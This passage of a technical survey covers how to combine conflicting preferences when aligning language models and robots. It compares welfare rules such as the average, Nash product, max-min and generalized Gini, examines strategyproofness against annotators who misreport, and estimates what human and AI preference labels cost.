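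Some of that disagreement is probably noise. If two objectives always agreed, but each label had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the measured conflict rate would be $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$, which is close to the rate in UltraFeedback. Errors can also hide conflict, for example when a rater who likes a response scores it higher on every objective. With only one score per objective, we cannot distinguish these effects from a real trade-off.

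The predictions were fairly accurate on HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, while training for shorter answers produced a clear trade-off. The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, where every model scored worse than the starting model on the second objective, even though the conflict rates were moderate and the correlations high.

Tsoi and Dönmez traced much of this failure to long, repetitive answers. The models trained on UltraFeedback produced up to about 970 words per answer, against 234 for the starting model, and nearly all of their answers repeated themselves. When the same models generated new answers under a rule that discouraged repetition, the length fell by more than half and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The HelpSteer models also became much less repetitive, but their average scores for each pair moved by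 less than 0.04. The new answers differed in wording and content as well as length, and the same reward model, ArmoRM, scored them, so Tsoi and Dönmez leave open whether the answers were better or ArmoRM just gives repetitive text lower scores.

The detailed scores also let us compare the trained models with the starting model when both write under the rule against repetition. For honesty and instruction-following, the average scores on both objectives are now higher than the starting model's at every weight. Truthfulness, which has the highest conflict rate and lowest correlation of the three UltraFeedback pairs, still falls. This is what we would expect from the measurements. But on HelpSteer, models trained to be more verbose now also improve on both objectives at every weight, despite the negative correlation, because the starting model's helpfulness score drops under the rule. Part of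 the apparent success on HelpSteer may therefore also have depended on how the models generated their answers.

Each of these models comes from a single training run, and ArmoRM's training data included both datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez tested the effect of the conflict rate more directly by retraining the second objective's reward model on conflicting pairs alone. For instruction-following, this moved the results towards a trade-off but did not quite produce one. The conflicting pairs were a much smaller training set than the agreeing ones, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to conflict and how much to the size of the training set.

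## What makes a policy a compromise

Keeping a separate reward for each party avoids the distortions of pooling, but the designer still has to choose one policy. For the two robot annotators this is easy, because the middle course M gives each of them 7 and wins whether the designer looks at the total or at the worse-off person. The choice is harder when treating the parties equally lowers the total. Suppose two parties score three policies as follows:

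| Policy | First party | Second party | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest | Gini, weight 0.7 on the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Mixed | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the three policies dominates another. The last four columns apply different welfare functions, which are rules for combining the parties' rewards into one score, and which policy scores highest depends on the function.

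### Four welfare functions

Let $V_i$ be the reward that party $i$ can expect from a policy, and let there be $k$ parties. The four rules score the policy as follows:

- average (utilitarian): $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i V_i$
- product (Nash): $\big(\prod_i V_i\big)^{1/k}$, the geometric mean
- worst-off party (egalitarian, or max-min): $\min_i V_i$
- generalized Gini: $\sum_i w_i V_{(i)}$, where $V_{(1)}$ is the lowest reward, $V_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, and the weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ add up to one

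The policy with the highest average reward also has the highest total. One more unit of reward counts the same whoever receives it, so Lopsided ranks first even though the second party gets almost nothing. Shirali and colleagues are the main defenders of using the average in this literature, for reasons given below.

The product protects against large proportional losses. Moving from Mixed to Lopsided raises the first party's reward by 43% and cuts the second party's by 67%, so the product falls. A policy that leaves any party with zero scores zero. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use the product as their main example, partly because the units of each party's reward don't affect how it ranks policies. Doubling all of one party's rewards doubles every policy's product, so the ranking stays the same.

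The max-min rule protects whoever does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, defend it by arguing that a single model should serve minorities as well as the majority, citing the economist Amartya Sen's account of the egalitarian principle. The rule ignores everyone else's gains. It ranks (4, 4) above (1000, 3.9) and level with (4, 9), although (4, 9) is better for one party and worse for nobody.

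The generalized Gini rule avoids that last problem if all its weights are positive. With two parties, the rule gives the average if half the weight is on the lower reward, and max-min if all the weight is. In the table, the rule picks Lopsided when the weight on the lower reward is below 0.6, Mixed when it is between 0.6 and 0.75, and Even when it is higher. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement learning work that optimizes this rule when the rewards are known.

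The average, product and minimum also belong to one family, which Zhong and colleagues write as

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i V_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

The score equals the average at $\alpha = 1$, tends to the geometric mean as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and tends to the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity. Mixed still scores higher than Even at $\alpha = -1$ (4.2 against 4) but lower at $\alpha = -2$ (3.9 against 4). By picking $\alpha$, a designer chooses how much total reward to give up for a more equal outcome.

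Using these rules also requires deciding who counts as a party. Shirali and colleagues average over people, so a group with 7% of the population has 7% of the influence. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight regardless of its size, and note that this is a moral choice. Under max-min, size has no effect, and a party of one person can determine the policy.

### The max-min method in language models

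Chakraborty and colleagues turned the max-min rule into a training method. They first sort annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's labels, then refitting each model to its annotators' labels. They must choose the number of groups in advance and know which labels came from the same person, but they don't need to be told which group anyone belongs to. During policy training, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

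In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a favourable case, because the two preferences are easy to satisfy together.

A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different tastes. The method sorted every annotator into the correct group within four rounds. By contrast, a single reward model trained on both groups' pooled data, with a 10:1 majority, predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

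The resulting policies differed in the same direction. GPT-4 compared each one with the original model on 50 prompts, using each group's criteria. Across three pairs of groups, the max-min policies' win rates by the minority's criteria were 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those of policies trained on the 10:1 data, and their win rates by the majority's criteria were no lower. But the max-min method had learned its two rewards from equally large groups, so pooled training on equal groups is a fairer comparison. Against those policies, the advantage by the second group's criteria shrinks to 2 to 8 points. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test a policy trained on the average of the two separate rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the max-min rule and how much from learning a separate reward for each group.

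### Two parties with opposite preferences

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the choice of rule with three options and two equally large parties, whose preferences run in opposite directions.

| Option | First party | Second party | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Policies A, B and C have the same average reward across the parties, but B has the highest product and the highest minimum. A generalized Gini rule that puts more than half the weight on the lowest reward also selects B. Pooled preference labels split evenly on every pair of policies, so chance variation in the labels may lead to A or C being chosen, which would leave one party with nothing.

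A policy could also toss a fair coin and pick A on heads and C on tails. Each party would then expect a reward of 1/2, as with B. Since Zhong and colleagues apply their rules to expected rewards, the coin toss scores as highly as B under both the product and the minimum. Where their analysis uses these rules, they allow only deterministic policies, which excludes the coin toss. But with many prompts like this one, a deterministic policy could answer A to half and C to the other half, and each party would again expect 1/2.

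To prefer B to the coin, the designer has to apply the rule to each outcome and then average the results. Every toss leaves one party with 0, so the coin's lowest reward is always 0, while B's is 1/2. This difference matters more when a decision happens only once, because the parties can't compromise by taking turns, as friends can when choosing films.

The example is also sensitive to small changes in B. If B gave each party 0.45, the coin toss would beat it under the average, the product and the minimum, but at 0.55 each, B would win even under the average.

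### Why comparisons seem to favour the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that the product and the minimum are not well defined when the rewards come from comparisons. Their argument has three premises:

1. The only evidence about each party's rewards is its answers to comparisons.
2. A rule should rank the responses in the same way for every set of rewards that fits this evidence.
3. The rule scores a response using only the parties' rewards for that response.

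From these premises and some mild technical conditions, they prove that the rule must be affine, which means a weighted sum of the parties' rewards plus a constant. The average is affine, while the product and the minimum are not. Other weighted sums are also affine, but Shirali and colleagues choose the average because giving some people more weight than others would need a strong justification.

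The product and the minimum fail because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to all of the first party's rewards in the A, B, C example leaves its labels unchanged but alters the scores:

| Option | First party, plus 10 | Second party | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1 |

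Maximising either the product or the minimum now selects C, the first party's least favourite option, because the first party appears well off whichever option is used. Adding anything above 0.5 causes this switch. The average still gives a tie.

This is a practical problem for max-min training. Each update identifies the group with the lower expected reward, and the result depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

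A second example shows why the rule must be a weighted sum. Suppose a rule is indifferent between rewards of (5, 5) and (7, 4), so it accepts a loss of 1 for the second party in return for a gain of 2 for the first. Adding 2 to all of the first party's rewards and subtracting 1 from all of the second's doesn't change how the rule compares any two options. The rule must then also be indifferent between (7, 4) and (9, 3), between (9, 3) and (11, 2), and so on. The exchange rate stays at 2 for 1 however badly off the second party becomes.

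Defenders of the product and minimum rules reject this because they want a loss to count for more when it falls on somebody who already has little. Applying either rule requires knowing how well off each party is, and comparisons between options do not provide that information.

### Choosing a zero point

The usual response is to set the zero of each party's reward by some other means. One method rescales each party's rewards so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. This removes the added 10, and B again has the highest product and the highest minimum.

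But rescaling makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the designer adds an option Z that gives the first party 0 and the second party −9. Both parties prefer A to Z, so nobody would propose Z. Yet after rescaling, the second party's rewards for A, B and C become 0.9, 0.95 and 1, while the first party's are still 1, 0.5 and 0. Maximizing either the product or the minimum now selects A. Rescaling also gives a party that hardly cares the same range as one that cares a great deal.

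Another method measures rewards from a baseline $V_i^0$, such as what each party would get if there were no agreement. Zhong and colleagues describe this version of the product rule, the Nash bargaining solution:

$$\max_\pi \prod_i \big(V_i(\pi) - V_i^0\big)^{1/k} \quad\text{with every } V_i(\pi) > V_i^0$$

Adding 10 to a party's rewards also adds 10 to its baseline, so the difference between them does not change. For a language model, the reference model could serve as the baseline, since comparisons show how much better or worse a response is than the reference model's responses.

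The choice of baseline affects the outcome. With baselines of (0, 0), the product rule chooses Mixed from the table at the start of this section. If the second party could get 2 without an agreement, the baselines would be (0, 2). The second party would then reject Lopsided, and the rule would choose Even over Mixed because its product, before taking the root, is 8 rather than 7. The second party does better because it has a better fallback. That seems reasonable in a voluntary agreement, but less so if the fallback is an old system that served one party well and neglected the other.

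Zhong and colleagues use a simpler approach in their main analysis, modeling each party's reward as a weighted sum of known features plus a constant. The constant is the same for all parties and large enough to keep every reward positive. They acknowledge that a different constant can change which policy wins. In the table, adding 11 to every reward makes Mixed and Lopsided tie under the product rule, and with any larger constant Lopsided wins, as it does under the average. The product rule was meant to protect the worse-off party, and a very large constant removes most of that protection. A shared constant never affects the max-min choice, because it raises every party's reward equally.

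None of this contradicts the theorem, because a rule with a baseline drops the third premise by using the rewards of other responses to score each response. Shirali and colleagues note in a footnote that the Borda count escapes their theorem in the same way, and they blame its flaws on this dependence on other responses. A designer could instead drop the first premise and collect different evidence, for example by asking each party which responses it finds unacceptable. In either case, the designer must justify the zero with something other than comparisons between responses.

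The average has a similar weakness, because rescaling one party's rewards can change which option it favors. If we double the first party's rewards, the options average 1, 0.75 and 0.5, so A now has the highest average, but B still has the highest product. Zhong and colleagues report more generally that, within their family, only the average is unaffected by shifts in a party's zero, and only the product is unaffected by changes in a party's scale.

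The theorem favours the average because comparisons determine the scale, through how consistent the answers are, and leave only the zero undetermined. But a party whose members answer carelessly will seem to care less, so the average will give it less influence. The theorem does not address whether consistency is a good measure of how much people care, which is a psychological question.

### Preferences that form cycles

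All four rules need each party to have a reward, which cyclic preferences rule out. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of somebody who judges a robot on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. Suppose three behaviours score as follows:

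| Behaviour | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Y beats X on speed and stability, Z beats Y on position and stability, and X beats Z on position and speed. These preferences form a cycle, so no behaviour is best. If the three columns are instead three people's scores, each person ranks the behaviours consistently, but majority votes form the same cycle, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

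A von Neumann winner is a policy, usually a random one, that no alternative beats on average. Let $N(a,b) = 2P(a \succ b) - 1$ be the margin by which $a$ beats $b$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everybody prefers $a$. With several parties, Zhong and colleagues average the margins over the parties. The winner is a list of probabilities $p$ that solves

$$\max_p \min_q \sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,N(a,b)$$

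where $q$ is the strongest opposing policy. Because $N(b,a) = -N(a,b)$, the best achievable value is 0, so the winning policy gets at least half the votes against any opponent.

Suppose X beats Z in 80% of comparisons, Y beats X in 70%, and Z beats Y in 60%. The margins are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The von Neumann winner chooses X with probability 1/6, Y with 1/2 and Z with 1/3. Against an opponent who always plays X, it gains $\frac12 \times 0.4$ from playing Y and loses $\frac13 \times 0.6$ from playing Z. These amounts cancel, as do the gains and losses against an opponent who always plays Y or always plays Z.

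For a short list of options, a linear program finds these probabilities quickly. Long tasks are harder because they have so many policies. A task with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million deterministic ones. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, the winner can be a policy that depends only on the current state, and that a linear program with 51 variables finds it in the 10-state example. For larger tasks they give an iterative algorithm, and they tested a neural network version on 13 tasks. Their method compares single steps of two runs, so it cannot represent preferences about a trajectory as a whole.

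The von Neumann winner depends only on the margins, so once there are enough labels, sampling an option more often does not change the result, though it can change the Borda ranking of a pooled model. Finding the von Neumann winner also doesn't require a zero point for anyone's reward.

However, a von Neumann winner is not necessarily a compromise. In the A, B, C example every margin is 0, so every policy qualifies, including always choosing A. Strong feelings also get little extra weight. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 10% of people find a response offensive, but it wins 56% of the votes, so the von Neumann winner always gives it. Zhong and colleagues show that with one or two parties who follow the Bradley–Terry model, the von Neumann winner agrees with the average. With three parties this can fail. The medium-length summary narrowly beats both the short and the long one despite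 having the lowest average reward.

### Annotators who misreport

An annotator who knows how the designer will combine the answers may do better by lying. A method is strategyproof if honest answers are always at least as good for an annotator as any others. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that neither the max-min method nor the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximizes the average is strategyproof.

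In robot terms, their example for the average has one annotator who cares only about speed and another who cares only about energy saving. A balanced policy scores 1/2 on both objectives, and a fast policy scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on energy saving. If both annotators answer honestly, the balanced policy wins with a total reward of 1, against 3/4 for the fast one. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike energy saving as much as they like speed, their reported reward for the balanced policy falls from 1/2 to 0, its total falls to 1/2, and the fast policy wins. The first annotator's real reward then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the other's falls from 1/2 to 0.

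Max-min does not prevent this. If the first annotator exaggerates more and gives energy saving a weight of −1.5, their reported reward for the balanced policy is −0.25. The lowest reported reward for the fast policy is 0, so the fast policy wins again.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one such annotator can destroy almost all of the average reward, even when everyone else is honest. The annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, and this false preference outweighs the genuine ones.

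Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case, which is 10% for ten annotators. They treat the training problem as an election and apply a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two candidates. In the worst case, the fixed voter wants the opposite of what everyone else wants, or the two candidates are worthless to nearly everyone.

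They also propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under an extra assumption. It estimates each annotator's weight on every feature separately and takes the median. Suppose three annotators' true weights on energy saving are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third claims 9 instead, the average rises from 0.53 to 3.23, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that still fit the labels. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator answers more queries.

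The extra assumption is strong. It requires that the available policies reach every combination of feature scores within a box, so that a high score on one feature never limits the score on another. If the features were speed and energy saving, one policy could maximize both. Annotators could still disagree about whether a feature is good or bad, but the delivery robot's basic trade-off could not exist. The proof therefore does not cover the kind of conflict that makes a compromise necessary.

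Another option is to pay annotators in a way that rewards truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that do this even when nobody can check the answers, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. Their results are mathematical and do not show how often annotators lie. An annotator has to know how a method works and roughly what the others want to exploit it reliably. This seems more likely in an organized campaign to influence a public chatbot than among contractors working through a list of unrelated pairs.

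### Offering several policies instead

Many of these difficulties arise because everyone has to share one policy. In the A, B, C example, giving the first party A and the second party C would give both a reward of 1, twice what they get from B. The two robot annotators would each get 8.4 from their favourite policy, compared with 7 from M. Each policy then serves one party, so nobody has to compare the zeros or scales of different people's rewards. If the method also learns each policy only from that party's labels, nobody gains by lying any more. Chakraborty and colleagues mention several projects that take this approach by fine-tuning separate language models for individual rewards.

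Separate policies are not always possible or desirable. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for using a single policy: a user's type may be unknown, and a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. Some outcomes are also shared. If both annotators live in the same building and use the same robot, a menu containing F, M and S lets them see the trade-offs before they choose, but they still have to agree on one of the three.

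## What a preference query costs

People have to answer comparisons whether they end up sharing one policy or choosing from a menu of policies. Researchers usually report this work as a number of queries. But one researcher can count as a single query what another counts as five, and an answer can take a few seconds or several minutes.

### What researchers count

Researchers may count the pairs shown to annotators, the labels on a single objective, the annotation sessions, the people recruited, or the hours of expert time paid for. These counts can be very different for the same dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains human ratings of two responses to each prompt for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness.

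| Unit | Number in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|
| Response pairs | 10,681 |
| Labels, one for each pair and objective | 53,405 |
| Individual scores kept | about 320,000 |
| Individual scores collected | about 640,000 |
| People recruited | about 1,000 |

The two score counts are estimates that assume three retained annotators per response and rely on the researchers' statement that they excluded about half of all annotations.

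The choice of unit can decide which method looks more efficient. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) count each label on one objective as one unit. Their method picks a pair and an objective together, while two rival methods pick only a pair and have it labelled on every objective. With five objectives and 300 labels per round, the rivals cover 60 pairs and the new method can cover up to 300. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs would be more appropriate if an annotator gave all five labels at once.

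Asking about several objectives for the same pair saves a lot of time when the texts are long, because most of the work is reading. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains comparisons in which the conversation averages 2,638 characters and each response 1,695. That is about 1,000 words per pair, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If each verdict takes another 10 seconds, collecting 300 labels takes 4.8 hours when 60 pairs are each judged on five objectives, but 20.8 hours when 300 different pairs are each judged on one. The difference is much smaller for robot clips that last a second or two.

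Some objectives cost more to judge than others. Adikari and colleagues point out that a non-expert can tell whether a robot placed an object correctly, but only an expert can assess how stable its grip was or how fast the robot will wear out.

Holding several sessions is a separate burden, because people have to come back. In a small human trial by Adikari and colleagues, each teacher answered 25 questions in each of eight sessions, with 60,000 training steps after each session. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *RLTHF* that asking for human labels in several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points over asking for them all at once. They saw no clear benefit from even smaller batches, and recommend about two batches.

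Two methods may both use comparisons but learn different things from them. Adikari and colleagues gave their own method 3,900 queries per teacher by default and gave MORAL, an older method, 5,000 in total. They note that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because MORAL uses its queries only to adjust the weights on rewards it has already learned from expert demonstrations.

### How long an answer takes

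The teachers in the human trial answered 200 questions each in under 30 minutes, or at most 9 seconds per answer on average. At that speed:

- 10,000 pairs judged separately on five objectives take 125 hours of attention
- 3,900 labels take 9.75 hours
- 260 labels, the smallest budget that Adikari and colleagues tested, take 39 minutes

The 9 seconds is an upper figure from a single small study whose teachers had co-written the paper and knew the task, so people new to it might be slower. But the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues reported for shorter clips would cut the 125 hours to between 42 and 69.

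Neither speed is realistic for chatbot responses. At four minutes a pair, reading all 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference once would take about 2,700 hours. At least three people judged each pair. They also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, and the researchers encouraged them to check facts online.

### What people are paid

Prices for preference labels are hard to find. The ethics statement in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes how the contractor, Scale AI, bases pay on the project, expertise and local living costs, but gives no amount. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses a figure of $5 per judgement, or $50,000 for one round of evaluation, but as an illustration rather than a measured price.

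Better figures exist for related tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people recruited through the website Prolific checked TikTok comments for hate speech. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers labelled opinions about particular features of a product or service. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers marked errors in generated text. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) covers deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several.

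| Task | Price per item, people | Price per item, AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| Opinions, three people per item | £0.41 | up to $0.0025 (self-hosted); about $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Errors in generated text | $0.50 | $0.0036 (o3-mini) |
| Meaning of "they" | $0.41 (crowd); $0.69 (students) | not priced |

The prices mostly depend on how long each item takes. The hate-speech annotators earned £9 an hour, about $12, so $0.083 pays for roughly 25 seconds of their work. Marking errors in a generated text took 129 seconds on average. At $12 an hour, the 125 hours in the example above would cost $1,500, and 3,900 labels would cost $117, before platform fees.

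Bad work raises these prices. In the pronoun study, the researchers had to disregard 23 of the 41 crowdworkers but still paid them, which raised the price of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Locally recruited students were cheaper, at $68.75 per 100. Per 100 correct answers, the crowdworkers were cheaper, at $59.82 against $85.13, but the $59.82 corresponds to the nominal price of $40.98 at an accuracy of about 68%, so it leaves out the extra cost of the discarded workers.

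*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates from professors' salaries that one expert review of a research proposal takes $54.90 of labour, and it puts the price of one AI comparison between two proposals at $0.0046. One review therefore costs about 12,000 times as much as one comparison. The ratio is smaller for a full ranking, because experts review each proposal once while the AI model has to compare every proposal with every other. Ranking 30 proposals takes 30 reviews or 435 comparisons, so the reviews cost 823 times as much. With 70 proposals, they cost 346 times as much.

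### How far annotators agree

A label is less useful if another annotator would have given a different one. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues calculated kappa for each objective in HelpSteer2, using a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Objective | First labels collected | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | After dropping disputed items |
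|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Even after all the checks, people agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness, so equal numbers of labels do not give equal knowledge of each objective.

The annotation effort seems to have improved the reward model. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, which has about ten times as many pairs, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, in which one person rated each response. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so annotation quality explains only part of the gap.

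Some of the improvement in agreement comes from filtering the annotations. The HelpSteer2 researchers used up to five annotators per response and kept the three who agreed most. The comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, which were filtered similarly, have a kappa of 0.89. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.39 for about 12,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons with three to five annotators each, while Wang and colleagues report 0.88 for the 9,125 comparisons in the released version. The filter probably explains most of that difference.

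Filtering and repetition help if the disagreement is noise. When each of three annotators is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, for three times the price. But if three of five annotators like short answers and the other two like long ones, keeping the three who agree most removes one side of a real conflict. The designer pays for all five answers and discards the two that a compromise policy would need. HelpSteer2 acknowledges that some of the disagreement may reflect individual preferences, and sets its cut-off to balance noise against the amount of data kept.

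### Are labels the bottleneck?

Vu and colleagues say that the extra computing their method needs is justified when human annotation is the bottleneck. The case for thinking that it is rests on four premises:

1. People answer at a fixed speed.
2. The number of labels grows with the number of objectives and parties.
3. Labels go stale as the policy changes.
4. Cheaper substitutes are unreliable.

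One person's speed matters little when thousands can work at once. HelpSteer3-Preference had over 6,400 annotators. In opinion labelling, each crowd study finished within two days, while the student annotators took several weeks. When more people can be hired, the constraint is wages rather than time. In simulated control, even one person may be fast enough. Adikari and colleagues needed three to five hours of computing for a typical training run, and the 260-label budget would take 39 minutes, but their default budget of 3,900 labels would take longer than the computing. Parallel work is impossible when a party consists of one particular person, and difficult when only a few experts are qualified.

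Adding objectives is less of a problem when they overlap. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness favour different responses in only 2.7% of the pairs that Tsoi and Dönmez examined, so a label for one nearly always matches the label for the other. Verbosity overlaps with helpfulness much less. Their correlation in HelpSteer2 is only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for correctness and helpfulness. A designer could save money by buying few correctness labels, but the 2.7% of pairs where the two conflict show how to trade correctness against helpfulness, and those pairs are hard to find. Adding parties brings no such saving if the method learns each party's preferences separately, so four teachers with 3,900 labels each have to give 15,600 answers.

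A person's verdict on two clips stays true when the policy improves, but the rewards that a model fitted to such verdicts assigned to old experience become outdated. Adikari and colleagues recalculated these rewards after every update, which takes no human effort. They also drew all their questions from clips recorded before policy training began, and their policies still came close to ones trained on the true rewards. This suggests that a varied set of early clips can stay useful for a long time, at least in these tasks.

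The premise has more support in work on language models. In the experiments by Vu and colleagues, the policy trains only on labels from the current round, although the small models that help choose questions retain what they learned in earlier rounds. Asking about an objective can also become less informative as models improve. Because newer models rarely write incoherent text, the average coherence score rose from 3.30 out of 4 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, and coherence ratings now reveal less about which response is better.

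### AI annotators

The last premise depends mainly on AI annotators, language models that answer the preference queries in place of people. In the price table, they are about 80 times cheaper than people for hate speech and about 140 times cheaper for marking errors. But the most expensive models can cost more than people. GPT-5.2 Pro costs about $0.36 per opinion label, assuming 10,000 tokens for each, while one crowdworker's share of the £0.41 is about $0.18.

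A language model can write a program to label preferences. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), 80 such programs labelled 20,000 pairs for about one fiftieth of what GPT-4's labels would have cost. Reward models trained on these labels scored about four percentage points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's.

The cost also depends on how many times the designer has to ask. AI annotators tend to favour a response because of its position, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows the model every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, which doubles the number of calls. People seem less prone to this bias. In HelpSteer3-Preference, where −3 means the first response is much better and 3 means the second is, their average rating was −0.003.

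How well AI annotators agree with people depends on the material. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a baseline accuracy of 74.7% against human preferences on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR, a set of summaries. HelpSteer2 lists GPT-4o's RewardBench scores as 96.6% for ordinary chat, 86.7% for safety and 70.4% for difficult chat. Newer models may well do better. These figures are all for one overall verdict, and there is much less evidence on separate objectives.

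Overall agreement can be misleading when objectives overlap. Suppose an AI annotator is asked about correctness but always chooses the more helpful response. On HelpSteer, it would be right on 97.3% of the pairs without ties, but wrong on every pair where helpfulness and correctness conflict. A designer who checked only overall accuracy would think the annotator nearly perfect but learn nothing about the conflict. Measuring agreement on the conflicting pairs alone would be more useful.

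AI annotators can also produce conflicting labels where people would probably see no conflict. Vu and colleagues, who used reward models as annotators, give an example with two short refusals to help somebody emotionally manipulate others. Under their labelling rule, the reward models would pick one refusal as more helpful with a probability of 88% and the other as more harmless with a probability of 93%. Vu and colleagues call this conflict uninformative because neither label teaches the policy how to be both helpful and safe. Problems of this kind may also help explain why conflict prediction failed on the AI-scored UltraFeedback data.

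The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that people are unreliable too. Annotators' agreement on the first coherence labels in HelpSteer2 had a kappa of 0.17, and a company can query an AI annotator hundreds of times for the price of one careful person. But repetition only removes random errors. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Repeating the query doesn't remove this bias. Swapping the positions of the two responses cancels position bias, but there is no equally simple way to cancel a bias toward a certain style.

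Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4, which the price per call does not reflect. They also note that in 2025 leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models themselves.

### Sending only some pairs to people

A designer can let an AI annotator do most of the work and pay people to correct it. Xu and colleagues do this in four steps:

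1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. The pairs are ranked by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. The method trusts the labels at the top and reverses those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees.
3. People label pairs from the uncertain region just above the reversed ones.
4. A new reward model learns from the trusted labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated, typically four times, so that the AI labels do not swamp it. Then the process starts again.

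With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less. Without any human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed at about 75% after five rounds. Language models trained with DPO on the corrected data did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels. On HH-RLHF, with an AI model as judge, they won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while those trained on human labels won 55.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to their method's removal of noisy human labels.

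If 6% were also enough for each of five separate objectives, the 125 hours of labelling would fall to 7.5. But Xu and colleagues tested only a single overall preference, and their method assumes that each pair has one right answer. When the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the method reverses the label without anyone checking it. This is sensible if the label is a mistake, but if it reflects an objective that matters in only a few pairs, or the preferences of a small group, the reversal removes a minority view from the data.

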